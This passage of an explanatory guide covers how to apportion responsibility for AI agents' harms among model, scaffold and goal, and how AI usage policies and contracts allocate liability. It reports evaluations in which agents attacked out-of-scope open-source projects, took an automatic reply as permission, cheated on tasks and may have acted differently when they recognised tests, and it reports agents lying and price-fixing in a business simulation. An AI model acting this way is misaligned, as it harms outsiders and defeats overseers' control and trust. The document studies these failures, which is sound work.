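When all three factors are present, 38 cases occur. Replacing the model leaves 8, so it prevents 30. Replacing the scaffold prevents 20, and changing the goal prevents 28. These figures sum to 78, more than the 38 cases that occurred, because most cases need more than one factor. On their own, the model, scaffold and goal account for 4, 2 and 4 cases, or 10 in total. Pairs of factors account for another 16. For instance, the model and goal together produce 18 cases, which is 10 more than they produce separately. The remaining 12 occur only when all three factors are present. Any of the three changes would prevent those 12, so the total of 78 counts them three times, and it counts the 16 twice.

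The figures of 30, 20 and 28 are therefore useless for dividing a bill, but they show which party could have prevented the most harm by acting alone.

The Shapley value divides the total exactly. Lloyd Shapley, an American mathematician, published it in 1953 as a way to share out what a group of players gains by cooperating. The method adds the factors one at a time, starting from the baseline, and credits each with the increase that follows. Because a factor's credit can depend on when it is added, the method averages over every possible order.

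| Order in which the factors are added | Model | Scaffold | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, scaffold, goal | 4 | 6 | 28 |
| Model, goal, scaffold | 4 | 20 | 14 |
| Scaffold, model, goal | 8 | 2 | 28 |
| Scaffold, goal, model | 30 | 2 | 6 |
| Goal, model, scaffold | 14 | 20 | 4 |
| Goal, scaffold, model | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| **Average** | **15** | **9** | **14** |

As a formula, the share of factor i is

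φ(i) = Σ [ |C|! × (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C with i) − v(C) ]

where n is the number of factors, C is any group of factors that leaves out i (including the empty group), |C| is the size of that group, and v(C) is the misconduct above baseline when only the factors in C are present. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of C come before i. For the model, the sum is 4/3 + 8/6 + 14/6 + 30/3 = 15.

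Shapley proved that only this rule has all four of the following properties: the shares add up to the total, factors that always contribute equally get equal shares, a factor that never changes anything gets zero, and the shares for two separate harms can be added together. These properties are attractive for a settlement, but they don't determine who counts as a player.

If one organisation supplies both the scaffold and the goal, its share depends on whether these count as two factors or one. As two factors, they give it a share of 9 + 14 = 23. As one factor, they add 8 cases if they join before the model and 34 if they join after it, so the organisation's share is the average, 21. The model's share rises from 15 to 17, although nobody has behaved differently. The change comes entirely from the 12 cases that need the model, the scaffold and the goal, because these cases are divided equally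 among the factors. The organisation gets 8 of them and the model 4 when there are three factors, but each gets 6 when there are two.

The organisation therefore gets a smaller share of the blame if it is counted as one player, and the lab gets a smaller share if the scaffold and the goal count separately. The same problem remains when decisions are counted instead of companies, because splitting the scaffold into two rows of the register, one for the mailbox and one for the missing approval step, can change the shares. Whoever does the calculation should fix the list of players before starting and show the result under at least one other list.

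Cost is another obstacle. Testing eight set-ups 100 times each takes 800 runs, which is affordable for a sales email but not for every task. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median cost of $429 per successful break-in by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a simulated company network. At that price, 800 runs would cost about $343,000. An investigator with less money can run only the full set-up and the three versions with one part replaced, which is enough to calculate the figures of 30, 20 and 28 but not the Shapley shares.

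Even a perfect set of reruns measures only how often misconduct occurs. If the full set-up misbehaves in 40 of 100 runs and the version with a safer model in 10 of 100, it is reasonable to estimate that three in four of the full set-up's cases depended on the risky model, but no rerun can establish whether the email to this shopkeeper was one of them.

### Comparing models in one set-up

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, carried out a large model swap in September 2026. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's models simulated cybersecurity exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. The instructions listed the networks that the agent was allowed to attack. The misconduct being tested for was a supply-chain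 attack, in which the agent tries to get malicious code into an outsider's open-source project. Other language models simulated all the responses, so no real project was at risk.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) puts the share of runs with such an attack at 29.2% for a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 never carried one out. Anyone attributing the 23-point gap between Astra and Sol to the model should first check that the other conditions matched.

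| Condition | Did it match for Astra and Sol? |
|---|---|
| Scenarios | Yes, but AISI ran GPT-5.5 on fewer of them |
| Safeguards | Yes. AISI switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity |
| Length of run | Same limit, though some runs ended while the agent was still stuck at an early stage |
| Belief that the exercise was simulated | No. In a later round, Astra's reasoning called its tool results fabricated in 89% of runs and Sol's did so in 24% |

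The mismatch in the last row is serious because an agent that thinks nobody is real may be more willing to attack. Souly and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the increase but cannot say how much. They still regard the attacks as a failure to follow instructions, since the targets were out of scope whether or not they were real. They also suspect that Astra sometimes used the simulation as an excuse. It once declared a string fake for being 63 characters long, when it had 64.

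The figures were measured with the safeguards off, so they describe the model's tendencies, not those of the product a customer would normally rent. An experimenter whose agent had the safeguards on cannot apply the figures directly.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., November 2026) reported the same evaluation for eight models. Astra's rate was 32% this time and Sol's was 7%, and both changes from the earlier results are small enough to be due to chance. Anthropic's Mythos 5 had the highest rate, at 60%. The rates for Anthropic's other models were 8% for Opus 4.8, 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. GPT-5.5's rate was also zero. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because it ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs.

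In these results, Astra's apparent contribution depends on the model used as the baseline. Replacing Astra with Sol lowers the rate by 25 points, and replacing it with Opus 5.5 lowers it by 32. Replacing it with Mythos 5 raises the rate by 28 points, so against that baseline Astra would seem to make the agent safer.

A lab may also point out that its newer model no longer misbehaves. Järviniemi and colleagues advise caution here, because Anthropic's newer models recognised much more often that their conduct was being tested. The models may have improved or may just be better at spotting tests.

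OpenAI's own results put the two models in the opposite order. OpenAI's safety overview of Astra states that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a blog post by the security company Socket, quotes OpenAI's figures of 48% for Sol and 0% for Astra for going beyond the authorised target. Both sets of results could be right, because a model's rate of misconduct depends on the task and the scaffold. An investigator should therefore give most weight to the comparison closest to the original run, and very little to a general ranking of models.

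Sometimes the choice of model makes little difference. In another AISI study, reported by The Decoder, five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to cheat on cybersecurity tasks in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. GPT-5.5, which never attempted to deliver malicious code in the supply-chain test, tried to cheat in 11.4% of runs, compared with 12.6% for Sol. AISI says models often described their cheating as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. If so, clearer rules might reduce cheating more than switching models would.

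### Changing the instructions or the scaffold

AISI took the ten scenarios that had most often led Astra to misbehave in early testing and added one sentence to the instructions: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. The person who writes the instructions can greatly reduce attacks with little effort. This is relevant to AISI's own live-internet runs in July, when, according to OpenAI, nobody had told the agents how they could use the internet.

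We can't tell whether the instructions mattered more than the model by comparing the 44-point difference for the instructions with the 23-point difference for the model, because the two were measured on different sets of scenarios. The instructions were tested on the ten scenarios that were worst for Astra, whereas the comparison with Sol covered the wider set. Both changes could also have prevented many of the same attacks, as in the worked example.

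The scaffold contributed as well. In those ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to do something specific in 82% of runs. Nobody was there to answer, so the scaffold sent its standard reply, "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement". Astra treated this as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automatic. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked, so the reply posed this risk only with Astra. Rerunning the scenarios with a scaffold that answers "no" would show how many of the attacks depended on the standard reply.

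Vending-Bench, the simulated business Andon Labs built before Project Vend, uses the same simple scaffold and system prompt for every model. In Latent Space's *Reality*, a podcast interview, the founders Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund say they wanted to test the model, not a particular scaffold. They accept that the shared prompt might still suit one model better than another for reasons no human understands.

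The interview covers lies, refund avoidance and price-fixing by Claude agents in Vending-Bench Arena, a version of Vending-Bench in which agents compete. This is good evidence that a model can behave dishonestly in pursuit of profit, but it doesn't rank models by honesty, because the benchmark measures how much money each model makes. To compare lying, somebody would have to count false statements in the transcripts and adjust for how many chances each model had to lie. Recent models have far more customers to deceive because they last the full simulated year, whereas early ones often went out of business quickly.

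An older Vending-Bench run shows how a model and a scaffold can share a fault. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave up and announced that it had closed the business, but the simulation had no way to close it and kept charging a $2 daily fee. The agent reported the fee to the FBI as cybercrime and, when nobody replied, sent increasingly frantic messages. Rerunning the task with a newer model would probably implicate the model, while adding a button for closing the business would probably implicate the scaffold, and both conclusions would be correct.

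### Restarting a real run partway through

An investigator can return to the moment before the misconduct, change one thing and let the agent continue from there. Järviniemi and colleagues did this for an incident in July 2026 in which Mythos 5 tried to attack a real programmer's project. Like the AI Village's agents, Mythos 5 worked from periodic summaries of its progress. The researchers edited the summary from just before a key step and restarted the agent from it in a simulator with no internet access.

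They applied as many as 16 edits, each adding evidence that the programmer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 edits. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs. So better information about the programmer probably would not have prevented the incident, but a direct prohibition probably would have.

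They also gave the summary to other models. Across ten models, with 225 runs each, the models continued the attack or prepared to in 42% of runs. Opus 5.5 never did. Mythos 5 was the most persistent, but a lab could not fairly describe the problem as unique to that model.

Even this careful method changed more than one thing, because the researchers also replaced words in the original summary, such as "persona" and "sim", that wrongly suggested the people were part of the exercise. They used neutral wording in all their experiments, so the results cannot show how much the original words contributed. They left Astra out of their main analysis because it recognised the simulation too often.

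Asking the agent cannot replace a rerun. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in circumstances where they said, when asked separately, that it would harm real people.

### Tracing a failure in the logs

Reruns are slow, so researchers have tried to identify the faulty component from the log alone. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Shaokun Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems and had language models look for the agent and step responsible. The best method for naming the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for finding the decisive step was right only 14.2% of the time. Newer models may well do better, but these results are a reason to treat an automatic verdict as a lead to follow up.

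Identifying the agent that made an error is easier than identifying the organisation responsible for it. If a "researcher" agent gives a "writer" agent a false figure, the fault may lie with the developer of the model both agents use, with the scaffold builder who gave neither agent a way to check facts, or with the experimenter who set an impossible deadline.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, trained monitors to read an unfinished log and predict whether the run was about to fail. The monitors did much better than chance on four benchmarks, and one version sorted the logs into patterns that a person can inspect. On a set of web-browsing tasks, for example, a poorly aimed search query was a warning sign with a risk score of 0.51 and typically appeared about a quarter of the way through the run.

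Hu and colleagues attribute that pattern to the developer of the search skill, for failing to limit what it retrieves. They attribute another, in which the agent switches to an outside search engine, to the platform operator. The monitors' results don't support these attributions, because a pattern that often comes before failure may be only a symptom, and the experiment does not include runs in which the developer had set the limits. A swap test could provide those runs.

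### The responsibility tensor

The same paper contains the most ambitious recent attempt to turn causal evidence into shares of responsibility. Hu and colleagues define a party's causal contribution as

κ = Pr(harm in the actual run) − Pr(harm in the run without that party's relevant decisions)

κ expresses the but-for test in terms of probability. The paper describes it as a "theoretical anchor" that investigators can approximate from logs, replays and controlled changes. In the worked example, κ is 0.30 for the model, 0.20 for the scaffold and 0.28 for the goal.

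A party's responsibility is then proportional to κ if a reasonably informed party in its position could have foreseen the harm, and zero otherwise. Because this standard is objective, a company can't escape responsibility by neglecting its own safety tests. The standard is also all or nothing, so a company that should have known gets the same result as one that knew, whereas Hilbert's scale distinguishes between the two.

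Any responsibility left over goes to an "institutional layer", meaning bodies that could have closed the gap through standards, certification, monitoring or compensation. The individual and institutional shares must add up to 1, but the equations don't determine the size of the institutional share because it is defined as whatever is left. If all three parties in the example could have foreseen the harm, their shares must be in the ratio 30:20:28, but together they could bear all of the responsibility or half of it.

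The responsibility tensor is a three-dimensional table. Each cell holds a number between 0 and 1 for one party, one harm and one aspect of responsibility. Hu and colleagues discuss eight aspects: law, morality, standards, regulation, ethics, values, practice and professionalism. They calculate a party's overall share for a harm as the weighted average of its numbers for that harm, with one weight for each aspect.

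The weights can matter more than the causal evidence. Suppose a lab is scored on only two aspects and gets 0.6 for practice and 0.2 for regulation. If practice has a weight of 0.8 and regulation 0.2, the lab's overall share is 0.52. Swapping the weights lowers the share to 0.28.

Hu and colleagues leave the weights to "domain-specific governance" and want the parties to record them before deployment. They consider it an open research question how to set the weights and adjust them as evidence of harm accumulates. In their example, they name the parties and aspects involved but calculate no shares. The tensor is therefore best used as a form for recording disagreements. The parties must still make the value judgements themselves, but to fill it in they have to write down judgements they might otherwise hide.

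No causal measure can divide the blame, because blame also depends on what each party knew. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a firing squad of ten marksmen, one of whom has a live bullet, though nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the other nine have 0. But all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10, because Chockler and Halpern's separate measure of blame takes account of what each person knew. In the worked example, the scaffold has the smallest Shapley share, at 9 of 38 cases. Its builder could still deserve most of the blame if it knew of the danger and kept quiet, as the software company did in the shopkeeper's case.

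## Reading the usage policies and contracts

The companies behind an agent may have agreed in advance who pays for a harm, regardless of how much each contributed to it. An experimenter who rents a model usually accepts both the lab's usage policy and commercial terms that cover fees, warranties and lawsuits. A customer that breaches the policy can lose its account and, more seriously, may have to pay claims that outsiders bring against the lab, if the commercial terms require it.

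Usage policies and contracts change, so an investigator needs the versions that applied on the day of the harm. According to *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Marks & Clerk, Anthropic announced a new usage policy on 8 October 2026, and it took effect on 12 November. The AI Village's Christmas emails were sent before then, so an earlier version governed them, but anyone who starts an experiment with Claude now has to comply with the new one.

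### Anthropic's usage policy

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits inputs to the company's products, including developers who reach Claude through a cloud provider and end users of other firms' products built on Claude. This clearly covers experimenters. It also covers scaffold builders who run Claude, for example to test their software, but not programmers who only publish code. An outsider who replies to an agent's email may also be submitting an input, though the policy can't bind someone who never agreed to it.

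The new policy's rules on deception matter more for agent experiments than its ban on needless cruelty to Claude, which drew most of the headlines but, as Marks & Clerk note, does not extend to testing and research. Users may not spread misleading information about a person or organisation, impersonate a real one to mislead people, or invent personas to convince people that they are dealing with a human. Another section covers deceptive campaigns, such as fake reviews and networks of false accounts. Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* quotes Anthropic as saying that this section applies to deception "of any kind (whether political or commercial)". The policy also forbids spam and unauthorised access to computer systems, but allows lawful security research that the system's owner has authorised.

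Consumer-facing chatbots and agents that communicate directly with "external users" must disclose that they are AI, at least at the start of each chat session or in the product's interface. An experimenter whose agent emails strangers could argue that this rule doesn't apply because an email has no session or interface, a shopkeeper buying stock isn't a consumer, and someone who has only received an email has submitted nothing and so isn't a "user" as the policy defines the word. These arguments are reasonable, but there is little reason to rely on them when the agent could disclose that it is an AI in one sentence at the top of each email.

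Stricter rules apply to decisions about hiring and pay. A qualified person must review the AI's recommendation before anyone acts on it, and the applicant must be told that AI was involved. If Claudius tried to hire a security officer today, as it did in Project Vend, someone would have to review the offer first. That reviewer "remains responsible for the accuracy and appropriateness" of the decision. An investigator can therefore look for a specific person who was responsible, which the policy's other rules rarely make possible.

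If Anthropic suspects that a user has broken the policy, it can warn the user or slow, limit, suspend or end their access. The policy does not provide for fines or compensation. Closing the university group's account would not help the shopkeeper, and it could make the investigation harder because the group could no longer rerun the task on the same model.

### When nobody planned the lie

Suppose the agent that sold reusable cups ran on Claude and the university group had accepted the current policy. The agent's claim that two neighbouring shops had sold out is misleading information about those shops, but the group had not asked it to lie and believed that a person was approving every email. Has the group broken the policy?

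The group would say no and point to the wording. The prohibitions cover using the products "to" do certain things. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, a help page older than the current policy, follows the same pattern in its examples, which include "using agents to" spam crisis helplines and manipulate online polls. In ordinary English, this wording implies a purpose. Someone who sets fire to the kitchen while making soup has not used the stove to burn the kitchen down. The group could add that Anthropic's contract warns customers that the model's statements may be false. If every false statement about a company were a breach, nearly every customer would be in breach.

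Anthropic could reply by citing a sentence near the end of the policy, which makes users "responsible for ensuring that agents they build or deploy" comply. It expressly includes actions that agents take through tools, browsers and connected systems. On that reading, users couldn't excuse an agent's violation by saying that they never asked for it. Some of the policy's rules also mention a purpose, such as the one against products that deceive people "with the intent of causing emotional harm". The rule on misleading information doesn't, which suggests that purpose is irrelevant to it.

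Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which incorporate the policy, also favor Anthropic. The rule on misleading information appears under a heading about "disinformation", which normally means deliberate falsehood, but clause M.6 excludes titles from interpretation. Courts tend to resolve ambiguities in a standard contract against the company that wrote it. M.6 is meant to prevent this by treating neither side as the drafter.

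One possible compromise is to use the agent's reasoning to decide whether the group is in breach. The group would be in breach if the agent had planned to make something up, but not if it had made a mistake. Nothing in the policy supports this distinction, though, and an agent's reasoning is not conclusive evidence of what it planned.

The sensible approach is to take each rule separately and check whether it mentions a purpose.

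| What the policy forbids | Does the rule mention a purpose? | Unplanned conduct | Probable breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading misleading information about a person or organisation | No | An agent invents two shops' sales | Yes |
| Promoting or facilitating spam | No | An agent with an open-ended goal emails hundreds of strangers | Yes |
| Gaining unauthorised access to systems | No | An agent breaks into an outsider's network during a test | Yes |
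| Creating fake personas | Yes, to mislead people | An agent claims to be wearing a blazer | No, unless somebody designed the persona to fool people |

An arbitrator might still hesitate to call one false sentence a breach, particularly if the experimenter had taken precautions. Whether it was a breach has little effect on whether the group keeps its account, because Anthropic can suspend access if it reasonably believes there was one, and can end the contract for no reason on 30 days' notice. It has far more effect on what the customer owes, because one of the customer's promises to pay depends on whether it broke the policy.

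### How other companies word the same duty

OpenAI's Service Terms include a clause on Apps, which connect ChatGPT to other services. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, reproduces the clause in *User Solely Responsible For App Actions* (2026). It makes customers solely responsible for "the actions you take using Apps". An experimenter could argue that a lie nobody requested is the agent's action, not one that "you take". Anthropic's wording leaves less room for this argument because it refers to actions that the *agents* take. OpenAI could answer that whoever enables an App and sets an agent to work has taken the action, and the clause also states that customers control which Apps are enabled.

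Google's terms are more general. In April 2026, Loyal Agents, a project that compares AI companies' terms, reviewed the consumer terms for Gemini, which dated from May 2024, before agents were common. Those terms made users responsible for what happens on their accounts. That kind of clause applies regardless of the user's purpose, so it covers even a lie that nobody planned. Google lists forbidden uses in a separate policy on generative AI. An experimenter with a Google model therefore has to check both whether the lie was a forbidden use and whether the account clause makes the experimenter answerable to Google anyway.

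Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that Meta acquired, has the plainest wording. According to *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions*, its terms make people solely responsible for their agents' "actions and omissions". Under those terms, the group would be responsible for both the false email and the agent's failure to correct it.

### What the Commercial Terms leave to the customer

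Anthropic's Commercial Terms are a contract between Anthropic and a "Customer", normally whoever opened the account, so it helps to find out early whose account the agent used. If the university group used its own account, the group is the customer. If the software company ran the agent through its account and charged the group a subscription, the company is the customer and the group is one of its "Users". The company would then be answerable to Anthropic for the group's conduct. Marks & Clerk warn businesses about this risk and suggest checking whether their own terms deal with it.

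Clause D.3 makes the customer responsible for evaluating whether outputs are suitable before using or sharing them, and for deciding where a person should review them. An agent that sends email without approval shares its outputs before anyone has evaluated them. D.3 also requires the customer to tell its users not to rely on factual claims without checking them. The shopkeeper is not one of the group's users, so the group would have met this requirement without warning the one person likely to rely on the email.

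D.5 is shorter and broader. It makes the customer responsible for "all activity under its account", with no exception for things the agent did unprompted. But it doesn't by itself oblige the customer to pay claims against Anthropic, because the indemnity lists the clauses that trigger it, and neither D.5 nor D.3 is among them.

Under L.2, Anthropic provides the service and its outputs "as is" and does not promise their accuracy. It also warns that a reference to a third party in an output may not mean that the third party endorses Anthropic or works with it. AI Village's agents falsely claimed a similar endorsement when they wrote that Heifer International had validated their tool. The warning protects Anthropic against its customer, but a charity in Heifer's position would never have seen it.

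Under D.2, the customer must cooperate with Anthropic's reasonable requests for information about how it uses the service, but the customer has no matching right to an explanation of why the model wrote something. Under K.4, however, a party that wants the other to pay a claim must cooperate in defending it. An experimenter may therefore find it easiest to get the lab's help when the lab has been sued and wants the experimenter to pay the claim.

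How much the lab can see also depends on the contract. According to Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, Anthropic normally has no access to a customer's inputs or outputs when the customer runs Claude on Amazon's or Google's cloud. But for certain "Covered Models", Anthropic may keep this material and review it for safety, even if it had agreed not to store it. An investigator filling in the register's column on what the lab knew should check the model and the cloud service before assuming that Anthropic could have watched the agent.

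### The two indemnities

An indemnity is a promise in a contract that one party will pay claims third parties bring against the other. Under the Commercial Terms, each party indemnifies the other, but the two indemnities differ greatly in scope.

Under K.1, Anthropic defends the customer and pays the judgment if an outsider claims that the customer's authorised, paid use of the service, or the resulting output, infringed intellectual property. That would cover a photographer's claim that an agent copied her work, but not a shopkeeper's claim for money lost on cups, because a false statement about sales figures doesn't infringe anyone's copyright.

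Even a copyright claim may fall outside K.1. The exclusions in K.3 include claims that arise from the customer's inputs, from the customer's changes to an output, or from combining the service with technology that Anthropic didn't provide, such as many scaffolds. The last exclusion applies only "to the extent" that the claim arises from the combination, so using another company's scaffold doesn't automatically cancel the indemnity. But if the scaffold fetched the photograph and the model only pasted it into an advertisement, the experimenter should expect Anthropic to dispute whether the indemnity applies.

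K.2, the customer's promise to Anthropic, covers outsiders' claims related to (a) inputs or other data that the customer or its users provided, or (b) their use of the service in breach of the usage policy, the Service Specific Terms or the restrictions in D.4, such as the ban on building a competing product. If the false email breached the usage policy, part (b) applies to a claim about it.

K.3 also releases the customer to the extent that the allegation arises from Anthropic's own fraud, wilful misconduct, violations of law or breach of the contract. The list doesn't mention negligence. An experimenter would argue that a court which holds the lab liable for negligence has found a violation of law. The lab would answer that the phrase refers to acts such as breaking a data protection statute. If it covered every finding of liability, the experimenter would hardly ever have to pay a judgment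 against the lab, even though K.2 requires the experimenter to pay such judgments. The lab's answer seems stronger, but "violations of law" is vague enough that the parties could dispute its meaning at length.

### Whether a system prompt is an "Input"

The contract defines inputs as "submissions to the Services by Customer or its Users". A scaffold normally sends the system prompt and the agent's task to the model through the customer's account, so the prompt very likely counts as an input. Even if the software company wrote the template and the university group never changed a word, the group still submitted it.

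Under this definition, inputs cover almost everything the model reads, including the search results, memory notes and incoming emails that the scaffold sends it. A court might say that a stranger's email is not the customer's submission, but the customer's software did submit it.

K.2(a) applies to any claim "related to" inputs. A model produces its output in response to inputs, so on a literal reading every claim about an agent's output is related to inputs. The customer would then have to pay for nearly any lawsuit over its agent, including one caused mainly by a fault in the model, unless K.3 released the customer.

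There are good reasons to reject that reading. Part (b) of the clause, which covers policy breaches, would be almost pointless if part (a) already covered everything, and courts prefer interpretations that give every part of a contract some effect. L.1 also requires the customer to have all the rights and permissions needed to submit its inputs, which suggests that K.2(a) is meant for complaints about the submitted material itself, such as a complaint that the experimenter uploaded a confidential customer list.

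A middle reading makes the indemnity depend on what the prompt contributed. If the system prompt told the agent to say that neighbouring shops had sold out, a legal claim over that statement is plainly related to an input. The connection is much weaker if the prompt only set a sales target and the model invented the statement. This is the fairest reading, and it would make a swap test of the prompt useful in a contract dispute. But the lab's lawyers are likely to argue for the literal reading first, so a careful experimenter should budget for it.

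### Who pays the $90,000

Suppose an experimenter paid Anthropic $12,000 in fees over the past year. The experimenter's agent made false statements to an outsider, and a court orders the experimenter to pay that outsider $90,000. The experimenter then asks what it can recover from Anthropic.

K.1 doesn't cover the experimenter's loss, because the claim has nothing to do with intellectual property. To sue for breach of contract, the experimenter would need to find a promise that Anthropic broke. It can't rely on a promise of accuracy, because L.2 disclaims accuracy. It might show that Anthropic broke a law that applies to providing the service, since D.1 requires each side to obey such laws. Without a breach of that kind, the experimenter has no contract claim and pays the full $90,000.

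If the experimenter does prove a breach, L.3's liability cap limits what it can recover from the lab to the fees paid in the previous 12 months. That is $12,000, which would leave the experimenter $78,000 out of pocket. It may get even less, because L.3 also excludes indirect and consequential losses, and the lab would argue that a debt to an outsider is such a loss. Suing for negligence instead of breach of contract doesn't avoid the cap, because L.3 covers negligence too.

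Suppose the outsider instead sues the lab and wins the same $90,000. The outsider never agreed to the cap, so the court can order the lab to pay all of it. If the indemnity in K.2 applies, the experimenter must then cover the judgment and the lab's defence costs. L.3.b removes the cap for indemnities, so the $12,000 the experimenter paid for the model that year doesn't limit what it owes. If the defence costs $40,000, the experimenter owes $130,000.

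If K.2 doesn't apply, the cap helps the experimenter, because it limits what either party owes the other. The lab might claim that the experimenter broke a different term, but it could recover at most $12,000 and would bear the remaining $78,000 itself.

| What happens | Experimenter bears | Lab bears |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider sues experimenter; lab broke no promise | $90,000 | $0 |
| Outsider sues experimenter; lab broke a promise and the full cap is payable | $78,000 | $12,000 |
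| Outsider sues experimenter over copyright; K.1 applies in full | $0 | $90,000 |
| Outsider sues lab; K.2 applies in full | $90,000 | $0 |
| Outsider sues lab; K.2 applies, but a third of the claim arises from the lab's violation of law | $60,000 | $30,000 |
| Outsider sues lab; K.2 doesn't apply, but experimenter broke another term and the full cap is payable | $12,000 | $78,000 |
| Outsider sues lab; K.2 doesn't apply and experimenter broke no promise | $0 | $90,000 |

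The figures exclude legal costs. In the first and fourth rows, which are the most likely if the false statements breached the usage policy, the experimenter pays the full amount no matter whom the outsider sues. The lab's share of the causes doesn't change this, however large a swap test shows it to be.

These numbers can change if the service is in beta. Anthropic's Service Specific Terms treat pre-release and preview products as "Beta Services". For these, Anthropic owes no indemnity, and its liability is limited to $1,000 or the past year's fees, whichever is less. In the second row, the lab's share would fall to $1,000 and the experimenter's would rise to $89,000. In the third, the lab would no longer have to pay the copyright claim. The beta terms don't reduce what the customer owes under K.2. Researchers are particularly likely to use beta services because they often want to test the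 newest model or feature.

The liability cap depends on fees "paid", so a group that has used only free credits all year could have a cap of zero. A project in its second month has a low cap because it has paid little so far, even if its agent is already emailing hundreds of people a day.

### OpenAI's business terms

Under OpenAI's Services Agreement, which covers business customers and developers, OpenAI and the customer are "not legal partners or agents but are independent contractors". Loyal Agents found this wording in the version dated January 2026. In law, an agent is someone who acts on another's behalf and can commit them to a deal, so the clause is not about AI agents. It is there to stop a customer from claiming that it ran its experiment on OpenAI's behalf and that OpenAI should therefore bear the consequences. A contractor that tests a model at OpenAI's request might have good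 grounds for that claim, and would want a different clause.

The terms for a newer OpenAI product, ChatGPT Business Hub, go further. The product launched in November 2026 and includes Business Agents, chatbots that each represent a particular business. Digiday's *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns* reports that the original terms, published on 10 November, appeared to make businesses give up certain claims against OpenAI, possibly including claims over content they had published before signing up. OpenAI revised the terms on 18 November, hours after Digiday first contacted it. The current version limits the release to claims that arise from the business's own Business Agent. A lawyer interviewed by Digiday thought customers could still sue for money, though they have given up the right to seek a court order stopping OpenAI from using certain customer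 data.

A release may be worse for a business than a cap, because a business that has released a claim can't recover even its fees. The release covers cases where the business's agent has said something false to a customer, which is when the business is likely to need OpenAI's help. A business that signed up on 12 November should keep a copy of the terms it accepted and check whether the revision replaced them.

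Other companies' liability caps resemble Anthropic's. Loyal Agents reports that Google's general terms set the limit at $200 or 12 months' fees, whichever is greater, and that xAI's consumer terms set it at $100 or the fees paid. ConductAtlas reproduces a similar clause from Meta's Commercial Terms, which sets the limit at $100 or the past year's payments. An experimenter who had paid any of these companies $12,000 in the past year would face a cap of $12,000. For free use, Anthropic's cap could be zero while the others start at $100 or $200, but all of these amounts are small compared with a $90,000 bill.

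### Meta's paused terms

Meta planned to put much more of the risk on its business customers. Its new Commercial Terms were due to take effect on 30 October 2026. Under the proposed section on AI features, quoted in a National Law Review article, customers would have been "solely responsible for" the features and any resulting content, and would have assumed all the risks. Search Engine Journal's *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20* (2026) adds that customers' responsibility would have included changes made by features Meta had switched on automatically.

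The new terms never took effect. Meta moved the start date to 20 November, then on 28 October delayed the terms indefinitely after complaints from publishers and advertisers, according to CNA's *Meta delays indefinitely its rollout of new commercial terms after publishers' concerns*. The complaints were mainly about Meta's use of publishers' content for AI. The Commercial Terms of March 2024 remain in force, so the "solely responsible" section is not a current rule.

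Meta's older terms for AI-generated advertisements, which still apply, use the same words for a narrower duty. An advertiser who uses or publishes the AI's output is solely responsible for deciding whether it is correct and suitable for the public. That is reasonable when a person looks at an advertisement before publishing it. The paused section would have applied even if nobody at the business had chosen the feature or seen the result. In that case Meta, not the business, would have had the chance to prevent the error.

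Meta's Business AI Terms, a separate document for customer-service agents, contain a broad indemnity. According to the National Law Review, businesses must cover claims against Meta that arise from their use of Business Agents, including lawyers' fees. The article mentions no requirement that the business has broken a rule, whereas K.2(b) of Anthropic's terms has one. In the article's example, a WhatsApp agent misstates a refund policy, and the business may face the customer's complaint directly and may also have to pay for Meta's defence. If a court ordered Meta to pay $90,000, the experimenter would probably owe the full amount under these terms, without any argument about inputs or unplanned lies.

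### Open-source scaffolds

An experimenter often pays nothing for the scaffold. Many open-source projects use the MIT License, which provides the software "as is", without warranty, and excludes the authors' liability for any claim or damages, whether in contract, tort or otherwise. The 12-month calculation does not apply because the experimenter pays no fees. If a fault in an MIT-licensed scaffold caused the $90,000 loss, the licence would prevent the experimenter from recovering any of it.

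The Apache License 2.0, another common choice, is slightly less absolute because it excludes liability unless the law requires otherwise, and it gives deliberate and grossly negligent acts as examples of such exceptions. If the software company in the shopkeeper's case had released its scaffold under the Apache License, the university group could argue that disabling the approval setting without telling anybody was gross negligence. Under the MIT License, the group would have to rely on the general law, under which courts in many countries refuse to enforce exclusions of liability for deliberate wrongdoing.

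These licences are fair for a volunteer who publishes code and never hears who uses it, but they seem less fair for a company that gives its scaffold away to sell support and hosting. The paid service usually has its own contract, in which the company may promise more than it does in the licence, so an investigator should find out whether the experimenter was using the free scaffold or the paid service at the time.

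Neither licence requires the experimenter to pay claims against the scaffold builder. If the shopkeeper sued the software company and won, the company would have to pay the judgment itself, whereas a lab in the same position could invoke K.2. A scaffold builder with valuable assets and an MIT-licensed product is therefore more exposed to lawsuits from outsiders than it may realise.

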